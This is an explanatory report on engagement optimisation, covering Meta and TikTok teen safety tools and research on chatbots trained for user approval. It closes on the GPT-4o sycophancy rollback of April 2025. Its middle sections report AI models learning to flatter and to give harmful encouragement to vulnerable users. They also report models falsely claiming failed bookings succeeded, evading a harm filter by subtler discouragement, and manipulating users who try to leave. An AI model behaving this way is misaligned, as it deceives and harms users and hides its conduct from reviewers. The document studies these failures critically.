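In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified before a jury in Los Angeles in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman who says social media harmed her mental health. Bansal (2026), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, quotes Kimberly Pallen, a trial lawyer who found his account of Meta's changing practices persuasive. Pallen said he acknowledged that certain policies reflected an earlier era and that Meta had since abandoned them. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for nearly 15 years and is suing it for sex discrimination, disagreed. She told Bansal that the company often framed its growth goals as maximising engagement, time spent and the number of times a day people opened the app. Eric Goldman, a law professor, said that nobody disputed that Meta sought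 engagement, and that the legal question was whether it had intentionally addicted users in a way the law recognises.

A company that drops its target for time spent can still reject safeguards that reduce it. In early 2020 Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, which its researchers had found made people compare themselves with others less. According to results quoted in the brief, the change reduced time spent by 0.29% and advertising revenue by 1%. Meta shelved the feature, then released it in 2021 as an optional setting. When it evaluated another safety tool that year, it again checked for losses of time and revenue. Time spent therefore acted much like a guardrail metric, whether or not any team was still told to raise it. Instagram has continued to measure it. TechCrunch's *Instagram tracked growing usage while targeting teens, lawyers argue* reports company figures of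 40 minutes a day in 2023 and 46 in 2026.

Meta also had safety guardrails, but according to the plaintiffs, one of them allowed changes to its ranking algorithm to worsen a safety measure by 0.24% for teenagers and only 0.1% for users in general. The reason may be statistical, since results for a smaller group are noisier and a tight limit would fail many harmless changes. Even so, a change could do more damage to teenagers than to other users and still pass the test. Meta's expert on algorithms, whom it later withdrew, conceded that it was "intuitively plausible" that the looser limit protected teenagers less than it should.

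### Tools that few teenagers turn on

A company can offer a time limit without much reduction in the time people spend on its app if it leaves the limit off by default. Suppose people who turn on the limit cut their use by 20%, but only 2% of users turn it on. If everyone else's use stays the same, average use falls by 0.4%.

Meta launched "Take a Break", which reminds users to stop scrolling, in December 2021. The team behind it wanted to test a version that would be on by default for new teenagers. According to Lieff Cabraser, leaders did not allow even the test, because they regarded the feature as a "one-way door" and thought reversing it would look bad. The team also planned to discard any version that caused a material loss in the company's main metrics. Meta released the optional version after forecasting that more than 99% of teenagers would not use it and that it would not reduce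 time spent or revenue.

SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, a report on the Oakland trial, gives higher uptake figures than the brief does.

| Optional Instagram tool | Uptake in the plaintiffs' brief | Uptake in Meta documents shown to the Oakland jury |
|---|---|---|
| Take a Break | 0.45% | 1.8% |
| Quiet Mode, which silences late-night notifications | 0.26% of Instagram users | 8.7% |
| Hidden like counts | 0.72% of users; 3.48% of young users in 2023–25 | – |
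| Limits on comments and messages from strangers | 0.08% of young users | – |

The two sets of figures may cover different groups or dates. The gap for Quiet Mode is large enough to matter, since 0.26% is a failure and 8.7% is a modest success for an optional setting, though it still leaves out more than nine in ten users.

Meta gave a different impression when it announced Take a Break. The day before Mosseri testified to Congress, he wrote in a post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. If 1.8% set them and 90% of those kept them, about 1.6% of all teenagers had a reminder. Mosseri admitted to the Oakland jury that Meta had not disclosed the low uptake of 1 or 2% of accounts. He called the uptake disappointing but said it had since improved significantly and the tools were now on by default in Teen Accounts.

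Employees had expected the problem. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded in court that Meta knew fewer people would use the tools if they were off by default. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on them in 2022 and 2023, testified that leaders did not approve turning on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, and that making such features the default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. Béjar compared Take a Break to an airbag that drivers have to switch on every time they get into the car. (Meta has since agreed to a two-hour limit that is on by default and that only a parent can remove, according to Fortune (2026).)

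Jurors also saw a passage about regulation that described Meta as sometimes complying "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that Fogu said he did not remember whether he had written it. The reported passage does not connect this description to optional tools that few people can find, though it would fit them.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

Turning a limit on by default does not make it effective if users can easily dismiss it. In March 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but a teenager who reached it could continue by entering a four-digit code.

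Evidence of how TikTok judged this limit became public by accident. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) drew on a multistate investigation of more than two years, and its redactions were so poor that reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could copy and paste the hidden internal material. A judge then sealed the complaint, but Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, had already reviewed the hidden passages for NPR. The Associated Press also saw them, and ABC News published its report as *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

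According to the complaint, TikTok chose three success metrics for the time limit, and none of them was reducing teenagers' time on the app. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". In an experiment, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107 (1.4%). TikTok had planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%, but it did not do so when use barely fell. WKYU (2024) quotes the complaint as saying that the decrease was far smaller than TikTok had expected and approved as acceptable.

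That last detail partly favours TikTok, because the company was prepared to lose about 11 minutes of use a day per teenager and lost only one and a half. The 10% limit on lost use therefore cannot be the direct reason the prompt failed. The choice of success metrics is a better explanation, since a time limit that earned good press coverage could count as a success without changing anyone's behaviour.

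But the 10% limit would have ruled out a strict 60-minute cap. If no teenager could have stayed longer than that, the average would have fallen to 60 minutes or less, a drop of at least 44%. Lieff Cabraser's brief alleges that TikTok's trust and safety team proposed a hard cap. The government relations team, which wanted a quick release to relieve political pressure, argued instead for a limit that teenagers could turn off. In the company's focus groups, half of the teenagers had asked for tools they could not just ignore.

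In 2021, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, began limiting verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocking them between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. This shows that TikTok's parent company could build a hard limit, though the rule is not a direct guide to what would work for 17-year-olds in the United States.

A project manager wrote of TikTok's time-management work, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the aim was to contribute to daily active users and retention. TikTok's research had found that many potential users stayed away because they believed the app was addictive, so a visible limit might attract them even if it did little for existing users. TikTok could therefore count the tool as a success for its effect on growth alone. In a separate lawsuit, the Hawaii Attorney General (2025) makes the broader claim that TikTok strictly limits any change,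 including a safety change, that could reduce time on the app.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He criticised news organisations for publishing sealed material and pointed to safeguards TikTok had introduced voluntarily, including default time limits and private accounts for users under 16. In his statement, he did not dispute the result of the experiment or say what the other documents would show. A Kentucky court has since refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*. The ruling allows the state to pursue its claims but does not establish that they are true.

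## Experiments with chatbots trained for long conversations and user approval

Meta and TikTok used engagement metrics to judge changes that their staff had designed. A chatbot company can instead build a system that searches for whatever replies raise the metric. Chai Research did this in 2023 on its app, where millions of people a day talked to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters.

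### Chai's search for engaging replies

The company published its method and results in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). In it, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot. They needed examples of good and bad replies to train a reward model that would score replies. Paying people to judge tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took the labels from users' behaviour.

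Under one rule, a reply counted as good if the user then sent at least one more message (two in later versions). Under another, it counted as good unless the user pressed the button to get a different reply. A third rule used the star ratings that the app requests for 5% of replies. No rule required anyone to judge whether a reply was true or safe.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a small language model that Chai had trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. For each message from a user, it generated four possible replies and showed only the one that the reward model scored highest. Chai applied to each reply the kind of selection that other companies apply to whole versions of a chatbot, and did not retrain the chatbot on the scores. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14% but took four times as much computing. An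 artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

In the most informative A/B test, Chai divided new users into four groups for 30 days. One group used the plain chatbot, and each of the others used the chatbot with a reward model trained on a different label. The table shows the change relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention at day 30 |
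|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, by 12.1%. The other two improved it by 24.7% and 30.3%. The margins are about 4.5 points, so chance could explain the difference between those two figures, but it is less likely to explain why both are higher than 12.1%. Turns per session was therefore a poor guide even to Chai's commercial goal. The paper's summary says that a gain of up to 70% in conversation length "translates" to a gain of more than 30% in retention, but the model that achieved that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

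All these figures are relative. If 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain raises that to about 13. Chai did not publish the underlying rates, and its paper still has placeholders for a few numbers.

Irvine and colleagues report only conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention. They did not measure loneliness, dependence or lost sleep, or check how often the winning replies encouraged self-harm or confirmed a delusion. A user who stayed up all night because he could not bring himself to leave the chatbot would have counted as a success.

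### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta went further than Chai by using a user signal to train the model itself through reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

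Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot. All three weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. The aggressive version received 28% more, or 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In offline tests, the average helpfulness score fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, and the safety score also fell for both.

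The aggressive version also produced too many goodbyes, with "bye" appearing in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% of the baseline's. Users often give hearts, like thumbs, at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, and training made such replies more common. When one user typed gibberish, the model kept replying with goodbyes. Replies from both heart-trained versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's.

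Training for approval can therefore push a chatbot to end conversations, while Chai's method favoured replies that prolonged them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies from six companion apps to users who said they were leaving. The manipulative replies fell into six types, including suggesting that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot and ignoring the goodbye. The study does not establish that training for engagement produced those replies. Instructions can also produce similar behaviour without any training. In *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by chatbots, instructions to prolong the dialogue or increase the user's dependence changed which manipulative tactics the model DeepSeek-V3.2 used.

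A more serious problem at Meta was that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Using a safety filter to remove such examples from the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias. Han and colleagues suggest it might be better to reward predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, instead of weighting them into every reply's score.

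They also propose using the reward model to decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A release rule based only on predicted hearts could block a version for correctly refusing more often.

### Simulated users who are easy to manipulate

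Dangerous advice is a more serious fault than unwanted goodbyes. Testing whether the same kind of training produces it would be unethical with real users, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by a language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model towards replies with positive ratings and away from those with negative ones, repeating the process until ratings stopped rising.

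The researchers first assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour in the situation being tested. In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and liked being encouraged. In a booking task, the reservation software failed, but the user could not see the error. The model learned to encourage the harmful plans and to say that the failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to play down the risks when users were unsure about a dangerous choice, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

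Many people using a chatbot for therapy would be angry if it encouraged them to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. A small group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and everyone else rewarded it for sound advice. The chatbot could not see which group a user belonged to, but it saw a short background description of each user, and these descriptions suggested that members of the small group were gullible or too dependent on it.

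Even when only 2% of users were in the small group, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody programmed it to make this distinction. It scored highest by telling the groups apart, because encouraging everyone would have earned poor ratings from 98% of users and encouraging nobody would have lost the approval of the other 2%. The model also learned to do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something in them distinguished the groups.

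Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity use other prompts, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse on these tests than it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A company that relied on those tests could therefore conclude that it had solved the problem.

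The other remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead avoided bad ratings more subtly, by discouraging users from booking at all. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy task, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned to give harmful advice from the borderline ones that remained.

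The researchers wrote the rules that determined what simulated users liked, so the experiment does not show how many real users would reward harmful advice. It shows how training can change a chatbot if some users would reward such advice and their messages reveal this. The researchers describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. In that setting, users enjoy the effects of a dangerous choice and then rate the chatbot more highly. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

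*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. A language model classified them by their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with potential for distortion than to conversations in general. This supports the assumption that users sometimes reward harmful replies, but it covers only users who chose to vote and does not show what training on their votes would do.

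### Training to win customers, votes and attention

Competition can reward dishonesty even when no one in the audience is unusually vulnerable. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who chose between the versions. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

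The researchers compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table shows selected results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Type of falsehood | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
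| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation almost tripled. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. The simulated readers saw only the competing posts, so an invented detail could make a post more vivid without any penalty. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications.

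Other results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% in the table. That difference of 0.32 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.45 points across repeated checks of the original Llama model. For elections, the summary pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. On social media, Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular.

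El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts, such as age and income, instead of biographies. The models again became more persuasive, on average by at least as much as before. They again used more populist rhetoric and misrepresented products more often, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training models to win over an audience often made them less honest, but how much and in what way depended on the audience.

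The gains in persuasion also appeared in tests with people. They preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result.

### Heavy use and loneliness

None of these experiments measured what happened to users afterwards. The best-known study that did is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

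Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were, on average, lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, assigned condition and each person's starting level of the outcome. Of the four outcomes, emotional dependence had the strongest link to daily use, with a coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

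These results do not show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much each participant used the chatbot. Suppose that chatbots have no effect, and that 100 of 1,000 participants lose a job or a partner during the month. They become lonelier and, with more time alone, talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of five. The heaviest users will then be the loneliest. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month does not solve this, because those losses happened later.

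The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was under 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. But intensive users at the start tended to still be intensive users at the end, and intensive users at the end spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. These results are consistent with chatbots displacing human company. But later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing were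 all measured at the same time, so even with a year's follow-up, it is equally possible that people who had lost touch with friends turned to the app. The links were small, and almost two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey.

Average effects look less alarming in randomized experiments. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, cites two other studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

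### Warmth that wears off

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied the chatbot's behaviour instead of the amount of use, which is closer to the choice a company makes before a launch. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to a very warm version that claimed to have feelings and personal experience. They set the warmth by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal calculations, which is more precise than instructing the model and harder for a user to override. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

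In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. They never rated the warm versions as significantly more helpful. But over the whole month, the warm versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. By the end of the study, people who had used them were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

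Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. In a separate analysis of 100 models, Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased from 2023 to 2025, and that the typical 2025 model was approaching the level that produced the most attachment.

Over the month, about 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less. The researchers treat this as a sign of dependence forming, though not as a clinical diagnosis. They estimate that warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

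These results show a problem with using either short launch tests or long-term retention to choose a chatbot. A test based on first impressions would favour a warm version, but most of its advantage disappears within a month. Retention might also favour the warm version because users had become attached, even though their health had not improved. The researchers measured participants' intention to seek AI companionship and told them when to talk to the chatbot, so the trial does not show how many would have come back on their own.

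Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a parallel study to the OpenAI and MIT trial. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial of 981 people would probably include only one such person, whose decline would barely change the average.

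## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and released it partly because users in a test had liked it. Some of the company's experts had said before the launch that something was wrong.

OpenAI explained the update in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* of 29 April and a longer one of 2 May that also describes how the company reviews new versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in The New York Times, reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*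 (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in The Wall Street Journal, covers OpenAI's use of customer feedback in training. The most detailed passages on training are in a blog copy of that article, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

### How OpenAI came to rely on return visits and preferences

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, asking why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, described return visits as a sign that people find the chatbot "useful enough to come back to".

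User preference was already a reason to release a model in August 2024. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4o that users "tend to prefer", according to experiments and feedback. The company said it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem, so it could not say precisely what users liked about the new version.

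Staff also trained the model on users' preferences. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same question and asked them to choose one. According to Low's copy of the article, people involved in the training told the Journal that GPT-4o learned from a distillation of these choices, and that staff called the approach "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

The Journal's reporters do not describe the mathematics of LUPO, but there is a standard way to turn such choices into a reward. A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and its training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices with this formula:

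P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose users choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The formula then scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If reinforcement learning on these scores continues long enough and nothing else counteracts the reward, the model will flatter nearly every time, even with users who chose the franker answer.

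Someone who worked on GPT-4o described the procedure similarly: the company trains a model to have the same preferences as its users, and then "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on them. But they did far better than expected when OpenAI anonymously entered one in LM Arena, a public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and topped the site's ranking with record scores. The ranking was not independent evidence that GPT-4o was more useful, because a model trained to win side-by-side comparisons should do well on a site that ranks models by them.

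Daily active users rose too. OpenAI displayed GPT-4o's contribution on internal dashboards, and managers celebrated it in staff meetings. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". The article gives no figures, and GPT-4o also had new image and audio abilities, so it isn't clear how much of the growth came from LUPO.

According to people who worked on the model and spoke anonymously, some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make it unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates. The article does not date or quote the warnings, so they could have been about flattery or something else.

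### How HH won the test

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, then compared them in A/B tests. A version that staff called HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. No published account gives the size of either gain.

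OpenAI confirms only that the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measure but does not say what they showed in this case. The claim that HH raised daily return therefore depends on the four employees' accounts. It is credible because several people made it and it fits what Turley and Wong said on the record.

OpenAI attributes the flattery to the combined effect of several training changes. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

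Two changes can each look harmless and still cause trouble together. In an invented example, a user asks whether to leave a job to start a doubtful business. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted user ratings (thumbs-up or thumbs-down), while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The first change gives the predicted ratings a weight of 0.2 and reduces the main reward's weight to 0.8. The second, made for an unrelated reason, adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's total. The frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.72.

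| Training (invented) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| With the first change | 0.72 | 0.66 | Frank |
| With the second change | 0.80 | 0.70 | Frank |
| With both changes | 0.72 | 0.76 | **Flattering** |

Staff who tested either change alone would still see the model favour frank answers, though by a smaller margin. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights it used. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

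OpenAI trained the model on thumbs ratings and also used them as one of the metrics in its A/B tests, so it would have been surprising if HH had done badly. A good result showed that the training had won users' approval, but not whether that approval reflected a benefit to them.

HH also had to pass a hands-on "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Model Behavior had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, but one member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off to the team. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language.

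OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and that it had to decide whether their "subjective flags" alone justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's framing put the burden of proof on the testers. The update would go out unless someone showed good reason to stop it, and the only people with doubts had no measurements to support them. Under the rules Spotify's researchers proposed, a guardrail metric would instead have blocked the update until there was evidence that sycophancy had risen by no more than a set amount. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it could not have produced that evidence either.

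### Four days, and then the March version

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. In its release notes, it mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and GPT-4o replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects more worrying examples. In one, a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Users picked such examples because they were striking, so the examples do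 not show how often the model behaved this way. But OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this could raise safety concerns.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Fortune. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

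The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced behavior". But during the episode Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. eWeek also traced the flattery to the March update at the time. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a later Journal article republished by To Vima, also says the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. None of these sources measured the difference between the two versions.

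According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The previous GPT-4o update in the release notes dates from 29 January, so going back further would have lost about two months of improvements. OpenAI compared GG with HH and judged GG better, probably correctly. It did not first set a maximum level of sycophancy for all versions, and GG might have exceeded such a limit.

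Choosing GG had longer-lasting effects than launching HH. Users had HH for about four days, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who spent many hours a day with a flattering ChatGPT throughout the spring and summer, some with devastating consequences.

### Where the accounts conflict

OpenAI and the two newspapers agree on most of what happened: users in the test liked HH, experts had doubts, OpenAI released it anyway, and training had given too much weight to what users approved of. The internal version names, the increase in users returning daily, and the accounts of LUPO and the early warnings come from employees, most of them anonymous.

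The accounts differ on what staff noticed before the launch. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

Both statements could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but did not record it in the formal review. Still, they suggest very different decisions. In OpenAI's version, executives overruled a vague sense of unease, while in the employees' version, a specialist team had identified a specific fault that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". The Times article does not establish whether the people who approved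 the launch had read the Slack channel. In July 2025, a Georgetown Law paper still raised the question of who those people were.

It is also somewhat unclear when OpenAI began to train on user signals. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI presented the thumbs-based reward as an addition in the April update. Three days earlier, it had said that it normally used signals such as thumbs ratings to shape its models. The Journal's sources say that side-by-side choices had helped train GPT-4o since before its release in May 2024.

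These statements are compatible, because thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices are separate data, and OpenAI may have used thumbs ratings in other ways before making them a direct reward. But if the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. When the company removed HH, it removed the new reward but kept a model it had already trained on users' preferences for a year. That could be why GG was sycophantic too, though nobody has published an experiment confirming it.

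### Growth over safety, or an unmeasured risk?

Critics can read the episode as a case of growth overriding safety. OpenAI had made users' daily and weekly return rates an important measure, HH raised them, and the company released HH over the objections of the team responsible for the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI also knew that models could become sycophantic. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

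The Georgetown Law brief adds that OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers over the previous year and, according to the Financial Times, had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. This is weaker evidence because the departures and cuts mostly affected research on far more capable AI and tests for dangerous abilities, and the brief doesn't connect them to the missing sycophancy test.

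The alternative reading is that OpenAI failed to measure the risk and so had nothing to weigh against the gain. HH had passed the safety tests, which dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and its staff were developing sycophancy tests, but neither had become part of the launch process. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, takes a similar view in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*. He writes that OpenAI did not know its model was disobeying the company's goals because it "hadn't run the right tests".

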